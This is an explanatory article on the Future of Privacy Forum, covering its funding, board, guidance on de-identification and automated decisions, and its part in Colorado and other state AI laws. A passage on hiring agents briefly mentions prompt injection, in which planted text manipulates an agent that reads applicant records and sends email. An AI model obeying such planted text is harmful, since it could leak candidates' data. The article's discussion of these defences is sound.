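# The Future of Privacy Forum and its work on AI and data governance

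## What is the Future of Privacy Forum, and who pays for it?

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit think tank in Washington, DC that works on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence. It also has offices in Brussels and Singapore. Its staff track legislation, write guidance for companies, comment on proposed rules, testify before lawmakers and run meetings between corporate privacy officers, regulators, academics and advocates. FPF's *2024 Annual Report* describes two roles for the organisation, which are supporting senior executives in privacy and AI governance and serving as "a public voice for balanced, technology-optimistic policy". Much of the argument about FPF is over whether one organisation can do both.

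### From privacy to AI

Christopher Wolf, who led the privacy practice at the law firm Hogan Lovells, founded FPF in 2008 with Jules Polonetsky. Polonetsky, who is still FPF's chief executive, had been chief privacy officer at DoubleClick, an online advertising company that Google later bought, and then at AOL. In *A Conversation with Christopher Wolf, Founder of FPF*, an FPF interview from around the group's tenth anniversary, Wolf recalled wanting a place to advance responsible uses of data while respecting privacy. He also argued that privacy is good business and a feature customers may like, but critics were hostile to FPF from the start.

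FPF was small at first. Wolf remembered that the first Privacy Papers for Policymakers, an annual event where scholars present research to officials, filled a room that held about ten people. The event now takes place on Capitol Hill. As a rough measure of FPF's growth, wages for non-executive staff across its two legal entities rose from about $1.0 million in 2017 to $5.5 million in 2023. Membership passed 220 organisations in 2024, and FPF now advertises more than 230 corporate members, along with at least 55 academics and 15 people from civil society.

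FPF expanded into AI gradually. Its 2019 tax return already listed a director of artificial intelligence. In 2024 FPF created the Center for Artificial Intelligence, which covers AI regulation, governance and compliance, with a Leadership Council to support it. Of the council's 30 founding members, 18 worked for companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, IBM and Workday. The rest were mostly academics and current or former officials, including a member of Italy's data protection authority and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator who was writing AI legislation at the time.

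The move brought FPF into an area of law with its own vocabulary. *Automated decision-making* is the use of software to make, or largely determine, a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. US state AI bills mostly concern *consequential decisions*, which affect access to things such as work, credit, housing, education or health care. The bills aim to prevent *algorithmic discrimination*, which is unlawful differential treatment or impact resulting from the use of an automated system. A common tool is the *impact assessment*, a written review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, usually made before anyone uses the system. The *GDPR* is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018. *Pre-emption* means that federal law displaces state law, and a *private right of action* lets individuals sue over a breach of the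 law instead of leaving enforcement to officials.

### Two legal entities

FPF's working body is legally named the FPF Education and Innovation Foundation. It is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct what they give, but it may not take part in election campaigns and may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its activity. A charity can choose a fixed limit on lobbying spending instead of that vague standard. For one with FPF's 2024 expenses, the limit would be roughly $870,000 a year. Nonpartisan research does not count towards the limit, nor does testimony that a legislative committee has requested in writing. Much of FPF's contact with lawmakers could fall under those exceptions.

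An older entity, called Future of Privacy Forum, was a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4). Such an organisation can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose and do some campaign work, as long as that is not its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction. *Future Of Privacy Forum*, a page in ProPublica's database of non-profit tax returns, lists the older entity's 2011 revenue as $2.0 million, when the foundation took in $135,000. By 2017 the foundation was the larger of the two. In 2024 the older entity reported revenue of $154,566 and no wages, and it has since dropped off the tax authority's list of exempt organisations.

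### Revenue, dues and sponsorship

The foundation took in $9,862,821 in 2024 and spent $14,356,624, according to Grantable's *Fpf Education and Innovation Foundation*, a profile on a grant-search service that draws on tax returns. This was its third deficit in a row. ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation* shows shortfalls of $1.6 million in 2022 and $4.0 million in 2023, which left the foundation with net assets of only $1.4 million. The 2024 loss should therefore have left its liabilities about $3.1 million higher than its assets. The older entity began 2024 with $3.1 million in net assets, ran a small surplus and ended the year with nothing, so it must have transferred out about $3.25 million. It most likely passed this money to the foundation as it wound down, though the published figures do not name a recipient. If so, FPF entered 2025 with very little in reserve and a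 greater need for its members' dues.

Contributions made up 92% of the foundation's revenue in 2023, and fees for services most of the remainder. "Contributions" is a broad heading that can take in dues, foundation grants and government grants alike. The dues have a public price list, on which the Future of Privacy Forum offers four levels of membership:

| Level | Price | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
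| Guardian | $100,000 or more | Periodic consultation with FPF staff on internal programmes or product reviews; management briefings in person; strategic guidance on public policy; membership of all regional councils |
| Chair's Council | $50,000 | A briefing for staff and management; membership of one regional council |
| Advisory Board Member | $35,000 | A seat on the advisory board; the network for senior privacy executives; legislative tracking and analysis; training |
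| Supporter | $15,000 | Topic groups and a monthly call; open only to start-ups and non-profits |

Most of this is what a trade association or a specialist consultancy might sell. The top level is different because FPF advises a company on its products and policy strategy while also briefing legislators on how to regulate it. But $100,000 is only about 1% of FPF's yearly revenue, so at list prices, losing any one company would do little financial damage. FPF depends far more on its corporate members as a group than on any one of them.

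Event sponsorship is a visible but small source of income for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). Its *Sponsorship Prospectus 2026* offers packages from $3,500 to $15,000 at five events. Sponsors get free or paid registration and their names on signs and websites. The more expensive packages can include a short speaking slot, a list of the companies attending or a place at a closed-door dinner. FPF tells prospective sponsors of its executive meetings that they will reach people with "both decision-making and buying power". If it sold every event package, it would raise $226,000, a little over 2% of its 2024 revenue. Companies can also sponsor a fellowship for $30,000.

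The Future of Privacy Forum's Advisory Board list is the clearest guide to which companies pay, since membership at $35,000 and above comes with a seat. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, TikTok, Salesforce, Workday, Netflix, Uber, JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and Pfizer all have people on the board. So do many large law firms and companies that deal in personal data, such as Acxiom, LiveRamp and TransUnion. Professors and consumer advocates also have seats, so being on the list does not prove payment.

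The largest recent foundation donor is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan. Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, another grant-search profile, shows that it gave $1 million in both 2023 and 2024 for general operating support, which FPF can spend as it likes. The Gates Foundation gave $475,000 in each of those years. Its grants tend to be for specific purposes. The foundation's *FPF Education and Innovation Foundation* (2021), the record of an earlier $660,000 grant, specifies privacy training for schools and universities and a study of privacy barriers in education. The Entertainment Software Association, the video game industry's trade body, gave money in 2025, according to Impala's *FPF EDUCATION AND INNOVATION FOUNDATION*, a profile on a non-profit data service.

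Based on these figures, the two big foundations provided about 15% of revenue in 2024. Impala puts government grants below 5%. That leaves roughly 80%, or $7.9 million, from companies, law firms and everyone else. This is close to the $7.7 million that 220 members would bring in at $35,000 a year each. Some members pay more or less than that, and grants are not always recorded in the accounts in the year a donor reports them, but the estimate is probably not far off.

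### How much comes from the government?

In February 2025 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, attacked FPF for the opposite reason, as a government-funded promoter of regulation. He wrote in an opinion piece for Fox News (2025) that federal agencies had obligated nearly $5 million to it in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. In a statement on 25 February, which now appears with an older Future of Privacy Forum (2024) press release, Polonetsky replied that over 90% of FPF's funding came from the private sector.

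Government funding of $5 million over three years comes to about $1.67 million a year. FPF's annual revenue averaged $9.5 million in 2023 and 2024, so the government's share would be close to 18% and the private share about 82%.

But an agency records an obligation when it commits to pay, usually on signing the award, and the recipient then draws the money as it does the work, often over several years. Both figures hold if FPF received less than about $950,000 a year from the government. Impala's figure for 2024, under 5% of revenue, implies less than $495,000 in grants. However, a tax return can list payment under a federal contract as a fee for services instead of a grant, and Polonetsky called this money both "grants" and "contracts". Fees for services came to 7% of revenue in 2023. If most of that were federal, the private share could fall to around 90% or just under. Polonetsky's claim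 is therefore plausible, though the margin is small, and Lonsdale's number does not refute it.

Granted AI reports a much larger federal total of $12.6 million, including $9.75 million from the State Department. This total is weak evidence because Granted AI does not explain how it calculated it, and its list of foundation grants contains several apparent duplicates. FPF cannot have received this much federal money over those three years, since it would come to 44% of revenue. The total could include the full value of multi-year awards, in which case the government's share of revenue might have risen later if the agencies kept paying.

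Polonetsky said the money supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are techniques for analysing data without exposing the people in it. The work on these technologies includes a research network that the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy pay for. Senator Ted Cruz demanded records about those two grants in a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). Polonetsky also said that FPF had neither sought nor received grants for its work on state legislation, which answers the charge that the federal government paid for state AI bills. That would leave general revenue, which comes mainly from companies, as the source of funding for the state work.

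### Who governs it

A board of directors oversees FPF. Wolf stepped down as board president in March 2024, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Alan Raul, Founder of Sidley Austin’s Privacy and Cybersecurity Law Practice* announced Raul as his successor. Raul is also a leading privacy lawyer from a large corporate firm. The directors are unpaid and part-time. The 2024 return lists four hours a week for Raul and one for each of the others, which leaves much of the work to the staff.

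Several directors are academics, including the prominent privacy scholars Anita Allen of the University of Pennsylvania and, on the 2024 list, Danielle Citron of the University of Virginia. Others made their careers in corporate privacy offices, often with some time in government. In a more recent, undated release, the Future of Privacy Forum announced the election of four directors, all of whom had held senior corporate posts. Anne Bradley had been chief privacy officer at Nike, and Peter Lefkowitz at Oracle, GE and Citrix. Nuala O'Connor was the first chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security and later ran the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. She has also worked for Amazon, Walmart and DoubleClick. Harriet Pearson went from IBM and Hogan Lovells to New York's financial regulator. In the same release, the Forum named Julie Brill a senior fellow.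 She served on the Federal Trade Commission, the main US privacy enforcer, from 2010 to 2016 and was afterwards Microsoft's chief privacy officer.

The separate advisory board has more than 200 members and no governing role. FPF says that they offer input, serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse its positions. A company's $35,000 therefore buys a chance to give input but no vote. Some members have policy jobs at their companies, including a vice president for public policy at Amazon and TikTok's privacy policy lead for the Americas.

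Polonetsky has run the organisation since its founding and earned $741,942 in 2024. The other senior policy staff listed on that year's tax return were John Verdi, who heads policy, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who heads global policy, and Amie Stepanovich, then vice president for US policy. In December 2025 FPF gave the US policy post to Matthew Reisman, whose job includes dealing with legislators and regulators (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025). He came from the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, another privacy think tank, and before that was a director of global privacy policy at Microsoft.

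## What does its guidance on data and AI say?

Most of FPF's guidance is voluntary for companies. Across subjects as different as credit scores and chatbots, FPF recommends stronger safeguards where the risks to people are greater. It was applying that idea to personal data years before it did much work on AI.

### Data in shades of grey

In *Big Data for All* (2013), Polonetsky and the legal scholar Omer Tene argued that older privacy rules fit data analytics badly. Those rules require companies to collect as little data as possible and to get consent for a stated purpose, but analysts often discover what data are good for after collecting them. Tene and Polonetsky wanted to relax the rules and, in return, require companies to give people their own data in a usable form and disclose the criteria behind decisions about them.

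Polonetsky, Tene and Finch (2016), in *Shades of Gray*, took a similar approach to *de-identification*, the removal of information that links data to a person. Academics and regulators had argued about it for years without agreeing even on terms, according to an article for the IAPP, the professional association for privacy officers. Privacy laws tend to apply in full to personal data and not at all to anonymous data. *Shades of Gray* offers a scale between the two. A record's place on it depends on whether the record contains direct identifiers, such as a name, or indirect ones, such as a birth date and postcode. It also depends on the safeguards that stop someone from working out whom the record describes, which include contracts and internal rules as well as technical barriers. Hospital records with codes in place of names would face lighter rules than named records, but heavier ones than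 aggregate statistics. A company would therefore benefit from removing names even if it could not make the data fully anonymous.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *A Visual Guide to Practical Data De-Identification* acknowledges that researchers have found ways to defeat every de-identification technique, but defends the practice because it allows valuable research at a lower risk. Some computer scientists think this understates the problem. The chance of re-identification depends on what other data an attacker may later obtain, so for most techniques nobody can calculate it. They prefer methods with a mathematical guarantee, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's record. Their objection is stronger for data that anyone can download, which contracts and access rules can't protect, than for data that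 stay inside one organisation.

### Sorting the harms of automated decisions

In 2017 FPF turned from data to the decisions companies make with it. For *Unfairness By Algorithm*, FPF staff reviewed books, articles and advocacy papers on algorithmic discrimination and sorted the harms they found into four groups: loss of opportunity, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty. The paper's chart also separates harms to individuals from harms to society, and illegal harms from those that are merely unfair. FPF discussed the same subject in comments to the Federal Trade Commission, which was preparing a workshop on injuries from the misuse of information (Future of Privacy Forum, 2017).

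A second chart matches harms to remedies, mainly according to whether a lawful harm has an illegal counterpart. For instance, keeping certain credit offers from some groups is lawful but resembles refusing credit to everyone in a neighbourhood, which is illegal. A news feed that shows people only familiar opinions has no illegal counterpart. People disagree about whether the lawful practices are unfair, and FPF wrote that without a consensus these harms "may not be ripe for legal remedies". This position is cautious, but legislatures often act before everyone agrees, and waiting for consensus favours whoever benefits from the current practice.

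FPF declined to rank the harms, and Ezzell (2025) also left them unranked when she updated the chart in *Potential Harms and Mitigation Practices for Automated Decision-making and Generative AI*. She widened the fourth group to "loss of liberty or life", which covers health care and physical safety, and added six risks of generative AI, including fraud, misinformation and the leaking of personal data from a model's output. She left out the debates over existential risk and over aligning AI with human values. Her list of remedies is organized by the stages of a system's life, from training through deployment to later review, and replaces the old scheme of legal counterparts.

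### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR already gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

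In May 2022, the Future of Privacy Forum published *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a study of how authorities had applied the article. It draws on more than 70 cases: 19 court rulings and over 50 decisions, opinions and pieces of guidance from regulators. These came from 18 countries of the European Economic Area, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. The study used public documents released up to April 2022, according to its introduction, which ComplexDiscovery's *Serving Mankind?* reprints. The collection is good evidence of how authorities reason, but it cannot show how often complaints succeed because unpublished decisions are missing.

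*ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) summarises how authorities read the article's two tests. A decision can be "solely" automated even when a person is involved, if their involvement is only token. Authorities check whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to reverse an outcome, and whether staff are trained in what to consider beyond the algorithm's recommendation. To judge whether an effect is "similarly significant", they look at how sensitive the data are, how long the effect lasts and whether the person loses income. Such questions were decisive in Dutch cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

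The study's main finding is that the GDPR protects people even where Article 22 does not apply. A French court annulled a facial recognition trial at two schools because the pupils could not freely consent. The Dutch regulator found that a government system for detecting benefit fraud breached the GDPR's fairness principle because it discriminated by taking applicants' dual nationality into account. When regulators found a system unlawful, they nearly always ordered changes as well as issuing fines. The study concludes that new laws, such as the AI Act then under negotiation, should fill clear gaps, and that they otherwise risk adding to legal uncertainty.

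The law on credit scoring was unsettled. The study's chapter *ADM and the GDPR Case-Law in Specific Scenarios* includes a 2014 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a credit score was not an automated decision if a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a stricter view.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, a lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. The agency told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case reasoned that SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that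 a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. As the law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people do not have to object before it protects them. Most regulators in FPF's study had already read it that way.

Another law firm, Arthur Cox, points out that SCHUFA left open how much a company must explain. FPF had flagged a pending Austrian case on this question, which led to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing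 over the algorithm is not enough. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

The 2022 study is now out of date on both points. Human sign-off no longer keeps a score outside Article 22 if the score largely determines the decision, and trade secrecy no longer automatically justifies refusing a request for an explanation. The study's British material is also out of date because, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, the UK has loosened its limits on automated recruitment while the EU has not.

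### Best practices for AI in employment

American employers had no equivalent of Article 22 to work from. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) attempted to supply standards for hiring, promotion and dismissal in *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023). Workday, which sells employment software, said the guidance came from a year's partnership with FPF, ADP, Indeed and LinkedIn. The guidance therefore covers products that its co-authors sell. Its endnotes cite two publications by BSA, a software trade association, and a paper hosted on Workday's website.

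The practices divide duties between *developers*, who build a tool, and *deployers*, usually the employers who use it. Both should test for bias, carry out impact assessments and keep an informed human in the process. Employers should not use AI secretly to hire or dismiss people, and developers should not call their tools "bias-free". FPF advises "extreme caution" with tools that infer emotion or judge people by their face, voice or heart rate, but does not call for a ban. Companies that use them should publish evidence that the tools work and are fair.

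All of this is voluntary. FPF's list of highlights uses words such as "prohibits" and "requires", but the document contains no penalty, reporting duty or outside check. FPF explained in an endnote that it had left out third-party audits because there were no agreed technical standards to audit against and no binding professional rules for auditors. It said a later edition might include audits once those existed. This reasoning is partly fair, since a weak audit can give false comfort. But New York City was already requiring independent bias audits of hiring tools when the practices came out, so audits were possible without a consensus on standards.

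### One screening tool, three tests

Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people apply to a company. A screening tool rejects everyone who lives more than 30 miles away, scores the remaining résumés and advances 120 white and 48 Black applicants. No human reads the other applications.

*Unfairness by Algorithm* would put this under loss of opportunity. The 2025 version of the chart lists almost the same example, a filter on distance from work that excludes people of colour, as unfair, not illegal. That label is doubtful because US law can also forbid a neutral rule with a disparate impact, one that falls much harder on a protected group, unless the employer shows that the rule is job-related and necessary to the business. FPF's own 2023 practices explain this in an appendix. The chart includes a warning that the classification depends on the legal regime, but an employer who relied on the label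 could miss a liability.

The tool would probably be unlawful under the GDPR. The 2022 study includes an opinion from Saxony's regulator on similar software, which ranked applicants by weighted criteria and would have been the only basis for choosing whom to interview. The regulator concluded that Article 22 applied and that the system did not seem to meet any exception. Since the SCHUFA ruling, having a recruiter approve the list might not avoid Article 22 if the recruiter relies heavily on the scores. It is less clear whether the software vendor would share the liability, because SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, whereas a vendor often handles data on an employer's instructions. A rejected applicant could ask how the tool used their data and might learn whether a closer address would have changed the result.

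Testing under the employment practices would reveal the disparity. The tool passes 20% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants, a ratio of 60%. This fails the *four-fifths rule*, under which US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. FPF treats the rule as a minimum. The employer should also tell applicants about the tool and have a person meaningfully oversee it. If the employer did none of this, the applicants would have no claim under the practices and would have to rely on discrimination law, probably without seeing any test results.

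### Generative AI and agents

The 2023 practices mostly concerned software that scores or ranks people. *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) revised them for generative AI and for *agents*, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. Experts from Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG and Workday contributed.

Gray and Rice ask companies to rate each use of AI on four factors: the quality and sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, how close its output is to the final decision, and how serious the consequences are. They recognise that a screen early in the process can settle the outcome for the people it removes, even though it is far from a job offer. They also set out five levels of authority that an employer might give a system:

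| Authority | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous authority | A human controls the whole process, including whether AI assists | Dismissing an employee |
| Advises | Produces scores or recommendations, but a human decides and acts | Ranking candidates |
| Acts with approval | Prepares an action that a human must approve first | Processing payroll |
| Acts with review | Takes a limited action that a human reviews afterwards | Approving time off |
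| Acts autonomously | Works within set limits under continuous monitoring | Sending alerts |

Combining the four factors is difficult because the choice of method can change the rating. Gray and Rice offer several methods, including a weighted score and using the highest factor as the rating, but do not choose between them. If the screening tool above scored 2 out of 5 for data, 2 for autonomy, 5 for closeness to the decision and 5 for consequences, a simple average would give it 3.5, which looks moderate, while the highest-factor method would give it 5. The rating determines how strict the other safeguards must be, so a company could lighten its own duties by choosing the average.

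The revision is more demanding than the 2023 text on some points and less so on others. It calls for tests of whether a generative system gives different answers to the same input, and for checks on what an agent can do as well as what it writes. It no longer calls on companies to publish evidence for tools that infer emotion, and instead treats such inferences as a sign of higher risk that needs controls. Gray said in the Future of Privacy Forum's announcement, *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices*, that safeguards such as auditing were "no longer optional", but the practices still do not call for independent audits. They also accept that companies will do some assessments under legal privilege, which may make staff more candid but can keep the findings from regulators and applicants.

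The forum advises that a company should have a lawful basis and a specified purpose before it trains a model on personal data. A vendor handling an employer's data should train models on that data only as the employer instructs. Gray and Rice give the example of an agent that schedules interviews and can read applicants' records and send email. The employer should restrict the agent to the records it needs, log its actions and stop it from revealing one candidate's details to another. Companies also need defences against *prompt injection*, in which someone plants text that manipulates the system.

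The practices on explanations may fall short of EU law. A language model's account of why it produced an output is not always reliable. When it isn't, Gray and Rice say, an employer should be able to describe the categories of input, the part the output played and what a human reviewer considered. They also say that transparency does not require a company to disclose trade secrets. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a person must be able to understand how a company used their own data, and a regulator or court may have to see the secrets. An employer in the EU that described only the categories of input could lose a legal challenge.

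Gray and Rice also recommend impact assessments, with developers focusing on a system's design and training data and employers on how they will use it. FPF's *AI Governance Behind the Scenes*, updated in 2025, describes how companies carry out these assessments. In discussions with companies, FPF found that they commonly follow the same steps: deciding that an assessment is needed, gathering information about the model, weighing risks against benefits, and then choosing and testing safeguards. Companies struggled to get information from model suppliers and to judge whether a safeguard had reduced a risk enough. These findings are based on companies' accounts of their own work, so they cannot show whether the assessments prevent harm.

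The EU's 2024 AI Act takes a more categorical approach than FPF. It classes many employment systems as high-risk according to their intended purpose. Gray and Rice find a division into high and low risk too limited, because a scheduling assistant and a tool that recommends dismissals are both employment software. The Act leaves some room for this distinction. Gray and Rice cite draft guidelines from May 2026 in which the European Commission suggests that tools recommending vacancies to job seekers fall outside the high-risk category. But a low score on FPF's scale does not exempt a company from the Act. FPF's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay* (2022) drew lessons for the Act from the case-law study.

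### Other work, and who uses it

FPF and the data company Immuta published a report on managing the risks of machine learning models in 2018 and another on the models' privacy and security weaknesses in 2019. FPF also runs the federally funded research network on privacy-enhancing technologies. Under its 2018 facial recognition principles, companies should get consent before enrolling people in systems that identify them. It worked with IBM on a report about devices that read brain activity, and with a car dealers' association on a guide to the data vehicles collect. Its Brussels office tracks EU law, and its Singapore office has compared consent rules across Asia-Pacific. FPF also set up the Israel Tech Policy Institute.

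There is little evidence that companies or regulators act on this guidance. Practitioners do read the GDPR study, and an article for the IAPP on automated decisions uses its criteria for when a decision is "solely" automated. Workday publicly endorsed the 2023 employment practices, but it had helped write them, and an endorsement does not show that a company tests its products as they recommend. The practices include no recommendation to publish test results, so outsiders have little way to check. FPF's 2017 comments to the Federal Trade Commission show that it submits its work to regulators, but this is weaker evidence than a rule or decision that relies on that work.

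## What part has it played in US AI legislation?

From 2023, FPF worked with many of the legislators who were writing state AI laws. Unlike FPF's guidance, these are rules that companies must follow.

### The multistate working group

FPF has played a part in US AI legislation through the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a network of state lawmakers and officials. Polonetsky wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* (2025) that several lawmakers had asked FPF in 2023 to host conversations between them and experts from industry, civil society and universities. In an open letter that the IAPP published in December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states said they had been working together since 2022, so the cooperation probably began before FPF joined it. By October 2024 the group had over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024).

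A steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency chose the group's topics. Maroney, the Connecticut senator who also sat on FPF's AI Leadership Council, chaired it. FPF helped the committee find speakers and reviewed offers from experts who wanted to present. Some sessions included outside experts, and others were only for lawmakers and their staff. According to FPF's web page *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, nobody could share details of the conversations with outsiders, including other FPF staff. FPF's corporate members had no contact with the group unless the committee invited one to speak. These rules limited the companies' access but also make it hard for outsiders to check what FPF contributed.

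Four members of the committee sponsored similar bills:

| State | Sponsor | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | James Maroney (D) | SB 2, in 2024 and 2025 | Failed both times; the Senate passed a much reduced version in 2025 |
| Colorado | Robert Rodriguez (D) | SB 24-205, in 2024 | Became the Colorado AI Act |
| Virginia | Michelle Maldonado (D) | HB 2094, in 2025 | Passed, but the governor vetoed it |
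| Texas | Giovanni Capriglione (R) | HB 1709, then HB 149, in 2025 | Became law after a rewrite that shifted its focus to government use of AI |

In their original form, all four placed duties on the developers and deployers of AI used in consequential decisions. Some of the wording also passed from state to state. *U.S. State AI Legislation*, an FPF report (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), traced the term "substantial factor" from Connecticut's bill to Colorado's law. The term set how much an AI system had to contribute to a decision before the law applied, and it was a compromise that satisfied neither companies nor civil rights groups. Companies had warned that a lower threshold, such as "facilitating" a decision, could cover spreadsheets. Civil rights groups feared that under a higher one, such as "controlling factor", an employer could escape the law by having someone rubber-stamp the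 output.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

The Colorado AI Act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A bank that used software to score loan applicants, for example, would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment, and would have had to notify applicants and report any algorithmic discrimination it discovered. The software's developer would have had to give the bank information about the system. Companies that followed recognised standards, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, could use that as a defence.

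The law never took effect in this form. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but worried that its complexity would drive technology companies away, and he urged Congress to replace state AI laws with a national one. In April 2025 Rodriguez and a fellow sponsor proposed removing the duty of care and delaying the law until 2027, as the National Law Review's *States Shifting Focus on AI and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reported. Their proposal, introduced nine days before the session ended, failed. Legislators later moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 in a special session.

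Polis then convened his own working group, separate from the multistate one. Supporters told legislators that the group's proposal had taken six months and hundreds of hours, according to Reed Smith's *SB 26-189 Colorado legislature kicks off CAIA rewrite race* (2026). The legislature passed the resulting bill, SB 189, on 9 May 2026, eight days after its introduction, and Polis signed it on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

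SB 189 covers technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explained that the proposal moved away from impact assessments, risk policies and reports of discrimination, and towards transparency and consumer rights. Under SB 189, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the software. If it turns someone down, it must explain the software's role, let the person correct wrong data and offer a meaningful human review. Other discrimination law still applies, but the bank no longer has to look for bias across all its applicants before anyone complains, which was the old law's main preventive measure.

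### What FPF asked Colorado to do

In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) sent Colorado's attorney general comments on the rules that would implement SB 189. Most of the comments concerned conflicts with the Colorado Privacy Act, which already regulates automated profiling. FPF wanted companies to be able to follow one process for both laws.

Some of FPF's suggestions would reduce what SB 189 covers. FPF called "materially influence" an untested standard and asked the state to consider an existing one, either from Colorado's own privacy law or from California's rules. California regulates only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. If a loan officer understands a credit score, weighs it against other information and can overrule it, SB 189 would cover the decision if the score affected the outcome, but California's rule would not. Colorado's legislature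 wrote its definition into the statute, so the attorney general probably could not narrow it that far by regulation.

FPF also suggested letting companies offer either an opt-out from automated decisions or an appeal against them, as in California. It argued that both rights address the lack of human judgement, so requiring both for the same activity would be "duplicative rather than protective". The two are less interchangeable than this implies, because an appeal may come too late for someone who has already lost a flat to another tenant, while an opt-out helps only people who know in advance that they want a human to decide.

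FPF wanted developers to disclose more. SB 189 requires them to give customers a general statement that covers known risks. FPF suggested that the statement also include any information customers need to comply with privacy and discrimination law. For example, a university that bought software to score applicants would then receive the results of any tests for disparate impact by race, sex or age.

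The same letter covered HB 1263, Colorado's new chatbot law. The law requires operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is not human, protect minors from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. FPF asked for examples of services that are exempt because they stick to a "narrow and discrete topic". A billing assistant would clearly be exempt and an open-ended wellness chatbot probably would not, but a tutoring tool that remembers earlier conversations is harder to classify. FPF also asked the state to define emotional dependence, a term that several states' laws leave undefined.

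FPF proposed that operators could rely on the age signals that app stores will send under another Colorado law, so that operators would not need to collect more data about children. It also warned that chatbots often miss indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts. It therefore recommended judging operators by whether they have reasonable, documented procedures, rather than expecting them to know for certain who is at risk.

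Three consumer groups, including the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2026), wanted the rules to go further and asked the state to close loopholes in both laws. The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August and set a hearing for 26 October. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reported that the draft rules include detailed standards for "materially influences" and for meaningful human review. The state would have needed to clarify those terms anyway, so the standards are not evidence that FPF persuaded it.

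### The attacks of 2025

The working group became controversial as the 2025 legislative sessions opened. On 7 January the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2025) argued in *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* that the Colorado framework was out of date. He thought an impact assessment might make sense for a bank's loan model, which has one or a few uses and may have learned from discriminatory lending records. But a general model such as ChatGPT has thousands of possible uses, and he argued that a business might need to assess each one. In his example, a plumber would have to write an assessment before using a chatbot to draft invoices.

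The plumber is a poor example for Colorado, because home repairs were not on the state's list of consequential decisions. The act also applied to uses, so a company would have had to assess a general model only where it was a substantial factor in a listed decision. But Ball's broader point has some force, because a small employer could easily use a chatbot to compare job applicants without realising that the law applied, and the chatbot's developer could not test every such use in advance. FPF's own staff later accepted part of the argument. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) wrote that risk assessments might suit AI agents badly because an agent makes many decisions in sequence, so the source of a harm is hard to trace.

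Ball also noted the overlap between the bills' sponsors and the steering committee, and wrote that the bills "seem to have emerged" from the group. Three days later, in his article on the same website, Polonetsky said that FPF neither drafted bills nor pressed lawmakers to adopt a particular approach, though he hoped the discussions would lead to more consistent state laws.

In February, Lonsdale, writing for Fox News, accused FPF of "drafting state bills" that mirrored President Biden's agenda. He cited FPF's federal grants, the sponsors' links to FPF and the similarity of the bills, but none of these shows who wrote the bills. He also argued that complicated rules help big technology companies because smaller rivals can't afford to comply.

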